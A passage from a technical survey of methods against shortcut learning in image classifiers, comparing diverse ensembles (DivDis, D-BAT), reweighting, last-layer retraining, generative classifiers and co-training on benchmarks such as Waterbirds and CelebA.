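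Waterbirds suits SED because some of its training images are exceptions to the shortcut. These images are hard for a network that relies on the background, so SED gives them large weights. When the correlation is complete, the training set has no such images. The hardest examples may then be blurry or mislabelled pictures, and training the networks to disagree on those does not push them to use the animal. Rubinstein and colleagues did not test SED on completely correlated data, where diverse ensembles would be most useful.

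## Choosing among the learned hypotheses, and comparison with single-model remedies

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all produce several hypotheses, and someone has to choose which one to use. Held-out source data can't guide this choice when the correlation is complete, because all the hypotheses fit that data.

If the hypotheses are imperfect, the one with the highest source accuracy can be the wrong one. In Teney and colleagues' collages, a small network could classify the digits far more accurately than the photographs, so choosing by source accuracy would tend to select the digit classifier even if the task was to classify the photographs.

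Lee and colleagues call the choice "disambiguation" and describe three ways to make it. The user can label the target examples on which the heads disagree most, label target examples at random, or inspect which parts of an image each head uses.

### Labelling target examples

In active querying, the algorithm ranks the target pictures by the total distance between the heads' outputs, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads. For example, if two heads give a desert cow probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 of being a cow, and a pasture cow 0.95 and 0.90, the distances are 0.9 and 0.05, so the desert picture ranks higher. A person labels the top m pictures, and the algorithm selects the head that classifies the most of these correctly.

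Random querying is simpler, and labelling can be done before training because the choice of pictures doesn't depend on the heads. But it uses many labels on pictures where the heads agree, and these don't help identify the better head.

Suppose the mix rate is 0.1, so an animal classifier and a background classifier disagree on a tenth of the target pictures. The chance that 16 random labels miss every disagreement is 0.9¹⁶, or 0.185. Both heads would then have a perfect score, and the user would have to guess. The user would need 29 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. With active querying, one label for a desert cow can be enough to choose between the heads.

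One label is enough only if the better head is reliable where the two heads disagree. Suppose the animal head is right on 80% of those pictures and the background head on the other 20%. Choosing by a single label gives the wrong head 20% of the time, compared with 6% for a majority of five labels and 0.4% for a majority of 15. On the stacked digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues found that one actively chosen label identified the better head, as did 32 randomly chosen labels. They used 16 actively chosen labels in most of their other experiments.

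They also derived the number of random labels that is always enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in target error between the best head and the second best. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average over random samples is far from its true value. For one head, the chance that the measured error is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2). For N heads, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most N times as large. If none is, the best head also has the lowest measured error. Setting 2Ne^(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ gives the formula.

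For two heads, a δ of 0.05 and a mix rate of 0.1, Δ is 0.1 if the animal head is always right, and the formula requires 877 labels. At a mix rate of 0.5, it requires 36. The 877 is far above the 29 labels in the example because the formula doesn't account for both heads being right on the same 90% of the pictures. The formula also doesn't cover active querying, which doesn't sample at random. The number of heads matters much less than the gap between them, since going from two heads to 20 raises 877 to only 1,337. A tiny gap requires a huge number of labels, but choosing the second-best head then lowers accuracy only slightly.

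### Inspecting image regions

Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps, to compare two DivDis heads on a source image of a digit stacked with a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one heatmap highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. A user who knows the task is about vehicles can choose the second head from this one image, without target labels. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison by using the object outlines that some image collections already include.

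Stacked images are an easy case for heatmaps, because each feature has its own half of the picture. The color and shape of a digit, however, occupy the same pixels, so heatmaps for a color classifier and a shape classifier might look alike. The user also has to know where the core feature is, and tumour tissue is harder to locate in an image than a truck.

### Averaging the hypotheses and flagging disagreement

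A user who can't choose among the hypotheses can keep them all and average their probabilities. If one model gives a desert cow a 95% probability of being a cow and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is then 0.69 nats, the maximum for two labels. If both models give a pasture cow 95%, the entropy is 0.20 nats. High entropy can be a warning that the training data did not determine the answer.

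Pagliardini and colleagues tested this idea with networks that distinguish zeros from ones. They blended an image of each digit as t · one + (1 − t) · zero, with t ranging from −1 to 2, so that only t = 0 and t = 1 gave real digits. The unlabelled data for D-BAT were the digits two to nine and some randomly cropped images. Ordinary ensembles of two networks were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes and confident about the strange images at both ends of the range. D-BAT ensembles were uncertain about those images too, and both kinds of ensemble were about 99% accurate on real digits.

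The D-BAT ensembles' uncertainty on these blended images varied widely between runs. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that training did not target such images, and that two models can differ in many ways. The ensembles' uncertainty is therefore an unreliable warning for inputs unlike the unlabelled data. On unfamiliar CIFAR-100 pictures, D-BAT had been less overconfident than ordinary ensembles. In the same experiment, they also tested MC-dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, and found that it was overconfident too.

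The amount of checking that warnings require depends on the mix rate. With an accurate animal classifier and a background classifier, a person would have to check 10% of the pictures at a mix rate of 0.1 and half of them at 0.5. But the person's answers also label pictures on which the models disagree, so a few answers could be enough to choose a model and stop checking.

Averaging the models without checking each one can lower accuracy. On Camelyon17, when D-BAT used unlabelled images from a hospital other than the test hospital, the average of its two models scored 85.9%, while the better model alone scored 88.8%. An ordinary ensemble scored 80.9%.

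### Scores that assume the right choice

Many published results for diverse ensembles don't account for the difficulty of choosing among the learned hypotheses. For the collages, Lee and colleagues report the highest test accuracy that any head achieved on each of the four blocks. This is oracle selection. It uses the test labels to choose the best head, so it gives only an upper limit on the accuracy a user would get. With a large collection, such as Teney and colleagues' 96 models, the best score may also be partly luck. Daniels and colleagues likewise used test labels to match ACE's heads to features.

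A user could follow Pagliardini and colleagues in choosing the better D-BAT model on labelled validation data, but would need suitable data. In the validation images for the colored digits and the stacked images, the shortcut was random, as in the test images. For Office-Home, the validation images had the same style as the test images. The Camelyon17 result is closer to real use because the labelled validation images came from a different hospital than the test images.

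On Waterbirds-CC and the other completely correlated benchmarks, DivDis selects one of its two heads using 16 target labels, which is a realistic way to choose. The heads differ so much on these benchmarks that oracle selection would probably give nearly the same scores.

### Reweighting rare groups

Several other methods try to produce one model that avoids the shortcut, so that nobody has to choose. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group:

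min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g)

Minimising the loss on the worst group protects against any change in the groups' proportions, because the loss on a mixture of groups is never higher than the loss on the worst one. The method requires a group label for every training example, so someone has to identify the shortcut and label thousands of examples for it. It also needs strong regularisation, because a large network can otherwise reach a low training loss in every group and still do badly on new examples from the rare ones.

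*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does not require group labels in the training set. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model in which those examples count several times. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up 19.1% of the errors but 1.2% of the training set. Across four benchmarks, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO.

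JTT still needs group labels on a validation set, because its results depend on settings such as the length of the first training run. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. But a small validation set can be enough. With 119 labelled images on Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9%, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%.

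Errors may also be a weaker sign of exceptions in more realistic data. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether measures of an example's difficulty identify the exceptions to a shortcut. One measure was the number of times a network learns an example and then forgets it. Its average precision was 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random ordering, but 35.9% on Metashift, a more realistic set of photographs, where a random ordering scored 30.4%. Two other measures beat random ordering on all five data sets, but training on a less biased subset did not reliably make a model more robust.

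### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that an ordinary network often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight. They trained networks on Waterbirds data in which the background always matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably already represented birds well.

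Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the last layer of the trained network with a logistic regression, trained on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. This training takes minutes but requires group labels for that set. They point out that nearly all competing methods use such labels to tune their settings, and argue that anyone who has them should use them to improve the model directly.

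Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers have lost. When digits were stacked on clothing, a new last layer could classify the clothing even if the digit had predicted every training label, but when they were stacked on vehicles, it could classify the vehicles accurately only if some training images had broken that pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without their normal textures. The share of images with conflicting shape and texture that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when a whole network was trained on the images without normal textures. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves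 models susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A generative classifier estimates the probability of the image given each label and picks the label with the highest p(x | y) p(y). In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from diffusion models. These classifiers add noise to an image, remove it once for each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest denoising error.

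A generative model has to model the animal as well as the ground, so it still has to learn other features after it has learned the shortcut. In an experiment with online comments, an ordinary classifier's gradients on examples that followed the shortcut soon shrank, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts, but a generative classifier's did not.

The method needs no group labels and no target data. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every model from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on the source distribution alone. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the first three data sets and accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17. DFR had no group labels in this comparison, so it balanced only the classes.

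| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Online comments | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 65.8% |
| DFR without group labels | 31.6% | 68.9% | 58.1% | 78.3% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% | 90.8% |

The gains are large on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 but negligible on CelebA. On the online comments, the generative classifier's accuracy on the source distribution was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM. The diffusion models also take far too much computation to be practical, since classifying an image takes many passes through the network for every label.

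Generative classifiers can still rely on shortcuts. In a simulation with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, a simple generative classifier did not rely on it when the core feature varied little within each class. When the core feature varied four times as much, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both on the source distribution and under the shift. The same tendency would presumably favor a shortcut that was always right and varied less than the core feature.

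### Cross-view consensus

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for exceptions by comparing several pretrained networks. A shortcut that is hard to separate from other variation in one network's features may be easier to separate in another's. The paper's method, CHORD, corrects a trained classifier in four steps.

1. Each network represents the labelled images as lists of numbers. Within each class, CHORD marks the images that lie closer to another class's average than to their own as possible exceptions.
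2. In the original classifier's features, it shrinks the differences between the possible exceptions and the rest of their class.
3. If this moves a misplaced image back to its own class, CHORD treats the image as a likely exception.
4. It retrains the last layer on equal numbers of likely exceptions and ordinary images. Images that several networks support tend to appear more often.

CHORD needs class labels but no group labels. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 84.3% when it used only the original classifier's features and 89.1% with the other networks. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced the other networks' suggestions with random ones, accuracy fell to 75.3%, so the suggestions carried information. On chest X-rays, CHORD reached 71.4%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 74.5% for Group DRO.

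Like DFR, CHORD works only if the original network still represents the core feature. It also needs the labelled images to include exceptions, which it finds and retrains on.

### Comparison on ordinary benchmarks

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the ordinary versions of two benchmarks, whose training data include exceptions to the shortcut.

| Method | Extra information | Waterbirds | CelebA |
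|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for training and validation images | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Group labels for validation images, also used in training | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| JTT | Group labels for validation images, used for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| JTT | Validation images without group labels | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| CHORD | Validation images without group labels, several pretrained networks | 93.1% | 89.1% |
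| DivDis | Unlabelled target images, group labels for tuning | 85.6% | 55.0% |
| DivDis | Unlabelled target images, target labels without groups for tuning | 81.0% | 55.0% |

On Waterbirds, DivDis's performance drops much less than JTT's when group labels are unavailable. On CelebA, DivDis also beats JTT tuned without group labels, but scores 26 points below JTT tuned with them. Group labels did not improve DivDis's performance on CelebA.

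The makeup of CelebA may explain this. About 44% of its training images show women who are not blond, and 1% show blond men. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be wrong on 45% of the images, so neither head can rely on gender alone and still fit the labels. Lee and colleagues say that DivDis won't produce diverse heads when only one function fits the training data well. An ordinary network probably combines hair color with gender, and a method that separates two complete rules is poorly suited to correcting that.

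### Comparison under complete correlation

The ranking reverses when the source data has no examples that break the spurious correlation. Group DRO can't give weight to groups that are missing from the training data, and JTT has no errors to collect if its first model classifies every training example correctly. On Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy was 26.5% for JTT and 47.1% for Group DRO, both below random guessing, while DivDis reached 82.4%. On MultiNLI-CC, JTT and Group DRO each scored about 40% and DivDis scored 71.5%.

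DivDis did not score highest on every task. On a CelebA-CC task with wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the shortcut, it scored 67.1%, below both ERM (71.9%) and Group DRO (83.7%).

On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with adding labelled exceptions to the training data and with running DFR on a group-balanced set of target images. DivDis with 4 target labels beat both alternatives with 128. DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two trained heads, whereas DFR has to set the weights of a whole layer from them.

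### Whether the comparisons are fair

DivDis had more than 4 target images in that experiment, because it had already trained on the original validation images without their labels, about 1,200 of them for Waterbirds. The other two methods had not. The result shows that unlabelled target images can replace many labels, which is useful when such images are easy to collect, but DivDis might not outperform the other two methods if they could use the same images.

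The Waterbirds validation images are evenly split between usual and unusual backgrounds, which gives other methods an advantage too. CHORD retrains its last layer on these images with their class labels. It needs no group labels, but on this benchmark it has labelled data that resemble the target distribution. Its gains on CelebA are therefore better evidence that the search for exceptions works.

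Pretraining and tuning can matter more than the choice of method. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7% in the original paper but 32.9% in the comparison by Li, Kumar and Pathak, who trained from scratch and tuned without group labels. Their generative classifier's 79.4% therefore isn't comparable to the scores in the table of ordinary benchmarks. Results on the online comments may not be comparable either. In Li, Liu and colleagues' table, the older methods all score about 69% or 70% and four recent ones about 80%, which suggests the evaluation may have changed.

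The comparison on Camelyon17 is more even. DivDis beat five methods that also use unlabelled images, so its advantage over them did not come simply from having extra images. But the generative classifier did about as well as DivDis without any images from outside the training hospitals.

In their collapsed-lung experiment, Lee and colleagues included a control that trained on its own confident predictions for unlabelled X-rays, without diversification. It raised the AUC for patients without a chest drain by 0.004, compared with 0.020 for DivDis, so most of DivDis's small gain came from diversification. However, Lee and colleagues had selected DivDis's unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. A hospital could do the same only if someone had already identified the drain as a shortcut and recorded which X-rays showed one.

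## What diversity alone cannot guarantee

Choosing among several hypotheses helps only if at least one uses the core feature. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the ideal ensemble as "spread-out" enough to cover every solution that fits the source data, so that some member is bound to be close to the solution that works on the target. The number of members needed depends on how many solutions fit the source data.

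With two labels, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to label 20 unlabelled pictures. A flexible enough network can produce any of them and still fit the source data, because the source labels only fix its answers on the source pictures. Each member of an ensemble gets at least 18 of the 20 pictures right under only 211 of these labellings (the one it predicts, 20 that differ from it on one picture and 190 that differ on two). An ensemble would therefore need at least 1,048,576/211, or 4,970, members to guarantee that one of them gets at least 18 right. To guarantee at least 90 right out of 100, it would need more than 10¹⁶ members, whereas DivDis and D-BAT usually train two.

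### Diverse hypotheses that are all wrong

Benoit and colleagues proved (Proposition 2) that for N unlabelled examples and two labels, there is a set of 2N − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half of the examples and none is right on more than half. This set is as diverse as the methods require, even though none of its members does better than guessing.

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. For four pictures, the rows are + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +, and reversing every sign gives four more. Each row labels the four pictures, with plus meaning "cow" and minus meaning "camel". Suppose the second row gives the true labels and the other seven rows are the hypotheses.

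| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Cow | Camel | Cow | Camel | 4 |
| Hypothesis 1 | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow | 2 |
| Hypothesis 2 | Cow | Cow | Camel | Camel | 2 |
| Hypothesis 3 | Cow | Camel | Camel | Cow | 2 |
| Hypothesis 4 | Camel | Camel | Camel | Camel | 2 |
| Hypothesis 5 | Camel | Cow | Camel | Cow | 0 |
| Hypothesis 6 | Camel | Camel | Cow | Cow | 2 |
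| Hypothesis 7 | Camel | Cow | Cow | Camel | 2 |

Any two of the seven hypotheses agree on two pictures or on none. Two hypotheses are enough to minimise the penalty in either D-BAT or DivDis. Hypotheses 2 and 6 always give opposite answers, so if they are fully confident, their D-BAT penalty is zero. Hypotheses 2 and 3 give each of the four possible pairs of answers once, so their mutual information is zero. They also predict the right proportions of cows and camels, so their DivDis penalty is zero too. Yet hypotheses 2, 3 and 6 are each right only half the time.

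The general proof starts from a Hadamard code, a set of 2N labellings of N examples where any two labellings differ on at least half the examples. The true labelling may not be in this set, so Benoit and colleagues pick one labelling from the code, find the examples where it differs from the truth, and reverse every labelling's answers on those examples. The chosen labelling then equals the truth. The distances between labellings stay the same, because reversing two answers to the same example doesn't change whether they match.

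The proof assumes that such a code exists for every N, but a Hadamard matrix can exist only if N is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The proposition is false for three examples. It would require five hypotheses, any two of which agree on at most one example, but no set of more than four labellings has this property. This error matters little for large data sets. With 1,003 examples, one can use the construction on 1,000 of them and label the other three arbitrarily, which gives 1,999 hypotheses that agree with one another, and with the truth, on at most 503 examples.

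Benoit and colleagues also extend the result to some cases with more than two labels. With three labels and nine examples, for instance, there are 26 hypotheses, none of which is right on more than three examples.

### What networks learn in practice

One objection is that the proposition describes only a worst case. It shows that useless diverse sets exist, but not that training will find one. Gradient training is strongly biased toward simple functions, and most of the million labellings of 20 pictures follow no simple rule.

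Benoit and colleagues tested whether this preference persists when a method forces hypotheses to differ. They labelled images with a hypothesis's predictions, trained two new networks on those labels from different starting weights, and measured how often the networks agreed on other images. A high agreement score means networks of this kind learn the hypothesis consistently. For comparison, they scored labellings that were correct on the source data and random elsewhere. The table shows results for networks without pretraining. The CIFAR-10 task was to separate five of the classes from the other five, with an artificial shortcut that always predicted the correct label in training.

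| Labelling | CIFAR-10, agreement score | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Waterbirds, agreement score | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random outside the source data | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT's hypotheses | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis's hypotheses | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The hypotheses were about as easy to learn consistently as the correct labels, so the methods had not produced arbitrary labellings. This supports the reply to Proposition 2. But the hypotheses were mostly wrong. The network's biases ruled out the vast majority of labellings without favoring the core feature among the rest.

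Pretraining on ImageNet substantially raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, while the agreement scores fell slightly, to 0.86. A high agreement score is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis is right.

### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues then trained D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The next table shows six of them, with average accuracy for Office-Home and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC. ViT stands for vision transformer. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining on unlabeled images.

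| Network | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT, MAE | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
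| ViT, DINO | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

The gap between the best and second-best network ranges from 11 to 21 points, depending on the method and data set. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels is the best choice for both methods on Office-Home, but with DivDis it scores only 22.7% on Waterbirds-CC, lower than ordinary training. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor basis for choosing a network. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was not the best choice in any of the four cases.

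On Office-Home, the choice of network matters far more than the diversity method, since D-BAT adds only 3 points to the best network. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT adds 38 points to the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels but almost nothing to the same architecture pretrained with MoCo-v2. A user would have to try several networks to find out how much D-BAT helps, and comparing them requires labelled data from outside the source distribution.

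Benoit and colleagues' best score for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC was 70.5%, lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the data set and trained DivDis without its usual random image alterations, which may explain the difference.

### More than two hypotheses

If neither of two hypotheses is right, a user might train more. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the second-best network for each method and data set, assuming that the user always picks the best hypothesis. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1%, while the third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%, so the extra models did not help. On Office-Home, a third model raised the best accuracy from 61.9% to 62.6%, and later models did not improve it further. Going from two heads to five lowered DivDis's accuracy from 49.4% to 48.4% on Waterbirds-CC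 and from 55.9% to 53.1% on Office-Home.

D-BAT's penalty gives a third model little guidance when there are only two labels. If the first two models confidently disagree about a picture, any label the third chooses will match one of them and contradict the other. The penalty therefore favors neither label, and it is lowest when the third model is undecided.

On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis became less accurate as the number of heads increased towards 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the penalty for similar heads becomes hard to optimise because it is averaged over all pairs. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads barely change the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. Choosing among that many heads is a smaller problem, because the number of labels required by Lee and colleagues' formula grows only slowly with the number of heads.

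More models did help Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty on the collages and Rubinstein and colleagues' ensembles on ImageNet, which average the networks' outputs instead of choosing one network. The negative result is therefore best established for DivDis and D-BAT on the two data sets that Benoit and colleagues used.

### Matching the network to the unlabelled data

The best architecture can also depend on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 task with two artificial shortcuts. The correct rule separated airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer from dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each shortcut was another way to divide the images into two classes. A simple fully connected network (MLP) learned the first shortcut more readily, and a ResNet-18 the second.

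The training set contained about 12,000 images, and both shortcuts gave the correct label on all of them. Benoit and colleagues also selected two sets of about 24,000 unlabelled images. In set A, the MLP's shortcut was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. In set B, the roles were reversed. They trained D-BAT with each combination of network and unlabelled set, and tested it on new images selected in the same way as the unlabelled ones.

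| Unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Set A: the MLP's shortcut is always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Set B: the ResNet's shortcut is always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

With the same labelled data in all four cases, changing the unlabelled images reversed which architecture worked. This happened because D-BAT works best when its first model is wrong on every unlabelled image. In set A, an MLP's first model is wrong on all the images, but a ResNet's is wrong on only half. As Benoit and colleagues gradually replaced one set with the other, one architecture improved and the other declined at a roughly constant rate.

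The mix rate therefore depends on both the unlabelled data and the shortcut the network learns, so images that suit one network may be wrong for another. However, the experiment was designed to produce an extreme reversal, and it covers only D-BAT. The reversal was weaker when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. The transformer scored 76.4% on the set that suited it and 68.1% on the other, and the ResNet scored 79.0% and 58.1%.

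### Building different biases into the members

Since a network's biases largely determine what it learns, Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture or pretraining method. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry had already tested a related idea in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021). They trained one network on images reduced to their edges, which removes color and most texture, so it had to rely on shape. A second network saw only small patches at a time, so it had to rely mainly on texture and color.

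These restrictions made the networks' mistakes more varied than different random seeds did. On STL-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the correlation between two networks' correct answers was about 0.5 when they had the same restriction and different seeds, but 0.21 between an edge network and a patch network. Averaging two edge networks gave 58.2% accuracy, while averaging an edge network with a patch network gave 61.4%, even though the patch network was less accurate on its own.

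Averaging was not enough when the labelled data contained a shortcut. Jain and colleagues used co-training, which trains each of two networks on the other's predictions for unlabelled images.

1. Each network trains on the labelled images.
2. The networks take turns adding unlabelled images to a shared pool, starting with those they are most confident about, and label them with their own predictions. An image can enter twice with different labels.
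3. Both networks continue training on the labelled images and the pool. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 20 times with a larger pool each time, until it includes all the unlabelled images.
4. An ordinary network trains from scratch on the labelled images and the final pool.

Co-training trains the networks to agree on the unlabelled data, whereas DivDis and D-BAT train them to disagree. Co-training's diversity comes from the restrictions on the networks, not from a disagreement penalty, which a network could satisfy with an arbitrary rule.

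Jain and colleagues tested co-training on two tasks in which a spurious feature was completely correlated with the label in the labelled data. For the first, they tinted every labelled STL-10 image according to its class and left the other images untinted. The second task was to predict gender on CelebA. The labelled data contained only blond women and non-blond men, while the unlabelled data had all four combinations of gender and hair colour in equal numbers. In the table, a self-trained network is one that has learned from its own predictions on the unlabelled images.

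| Method | Tinted STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, labelled data only | 14.0% | 67.1% |
| Patch network, labelled data only | 13.1% | 69.4% |
| Edge network, labelled data only | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| Edge network, self-trained | 57.3% | 85.7% |
| Ensemble of self-trained edge and patch networks | 48.3% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary network taught by the self-trained edge network | 57.8% | 86.6% |
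| Ordinary network taught by co-training | 57.9% | 92.0% |

On the tinted images, the patch network reached 55.3% accuracy with co-training, compared with 13.5% with self-training. But the final network was no better than one taught by the edge network alone, so the patch network had contributed nothing useful. On CelebA, the patch network did contribute: co-training beat teaching by the edge network alone by 5 points. Most of that gain came from images of women who were not blond, a combination missing from the labelled data.

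Like DivDis and D-BAT, the method needs unlabelled images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. When Jain and colleagues made the unlabelled CelebA images as skewed as the labelled ones, final accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.5%.

The method also needs at least one network that can't easily use the shortcut. Both shortcuts in these tests were colors, which edge detection mostly removes. A chest drain would still be visible as a pair of edges, so the edge network could learn it and teach it to the other network. Choosing how to restrict a network therefore takes some knowledge of the shortcut, which diverse ensembles were supposed to make unnecessary.

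Using different optimisers is a way to add variety that takes less compute. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) maintains several versions of a model while adapting it to unlabelled test images. In one experiment, each of three versions had its own optimiser. With a penalty on similar gradients, the method beat an existing single-model adaptation method by 2.5 to 3.2 points on corrupted ImageNet images. Corruptions such as fog are not spurious correlations, so this is only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

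### Several shortcuts at once

Most of the benchmarks have one shortcut, but real data can have many. Suppose eight shortcuts and the core feature all predict every source label. Then nine single-feature rules fit the source data, and they form 36 pairs. Only eight of these pairs include the core feature. In the other 28, both rules rely on shortcuts, and a method that only requires two rules to differ may accept any of these pairs.

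Networks rely on some shortcuts more than others. *MiMu* (2025) added watermarks to photographs whose backgrounds also predicted the label, and found that models relied more on the background than on the watermark. With both shortcuts present, accuracy on images with changed backgrounds fell between the accuracies with each shortcut alone, because the watermark reduced the models' reliance on the background.

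Because shortcuts can interact, removing one can make some predictions worse. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this effect with a linear model in which each feature adds to the score when it points to the correct label and subtracts from it otherwise. A feature that is right with probability ρ in training has a weight of ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). If the core feature is right 95% of the time, the background 98% and a watermark 90%, their weights are 2.94, 3.89 and 2.20.

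For a picture with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the score is 2.94 − 3.89 + 2.20 = 1.25, so the prediction is correct. If someone edits the training pictures so that the watermark no longer predicts the label, the model stops using it, the score drops to −0.95, and the prediction becomes wrong. The same change improves the worst-case score, for a picture on which both shortcuts mislead, from −3.15 to −0.95. Removing the background's influence instead leaves a score of at least 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74, so the model classifies every picture correctly as long as the core feature is right.

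Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. Training on edited images with random backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both backgrounds and watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

In another experiment, networks learned to tell cats from dogs in images with four shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the correct label 95% of the time. Networks trained the ordinary way scored 99.2% on new images from the same distribution and 0% on the worst group. Even with group labels, Group DRO reached only 34.4% on the worst group. If the shortcuts err independently, the 8,000 training images should include an average of 0.05 images on which all four are wrong, so the group that should get the most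 extra weight is usually empty.

Editing the images to randomise all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. When Alavi retrained only the last layer on edited images, it reached 19.0%, because the rest of the network, trained from scratch, had never learned to represent the animals. On the watermarked birds, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer achieved 95.7%.

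Each shortcut is also harder to detect when there are many. With eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the network's prediction, because the other seven still favored the original answer. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the network's score revealed all eight. Alavi did not test DivDis or D-BAT, so how they behave with this many shortcuts is unknown.

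### Larger networks and language models

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tests whether forced diversity works beyond small networks. Its first method trains a network several times on the same data. After each round, the method finds the three strongest directions in every weight matrix and prevents later rounds from using them. On the stacked digits and vehicles, the network relied on the digit alone in early rounds. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle for the other kind caused errors on more than 60% of images, so the network now depended on the vehicle. The method used no unlabelled data, but accuracy on ordinary test images fell as the network switched to the harder feature.

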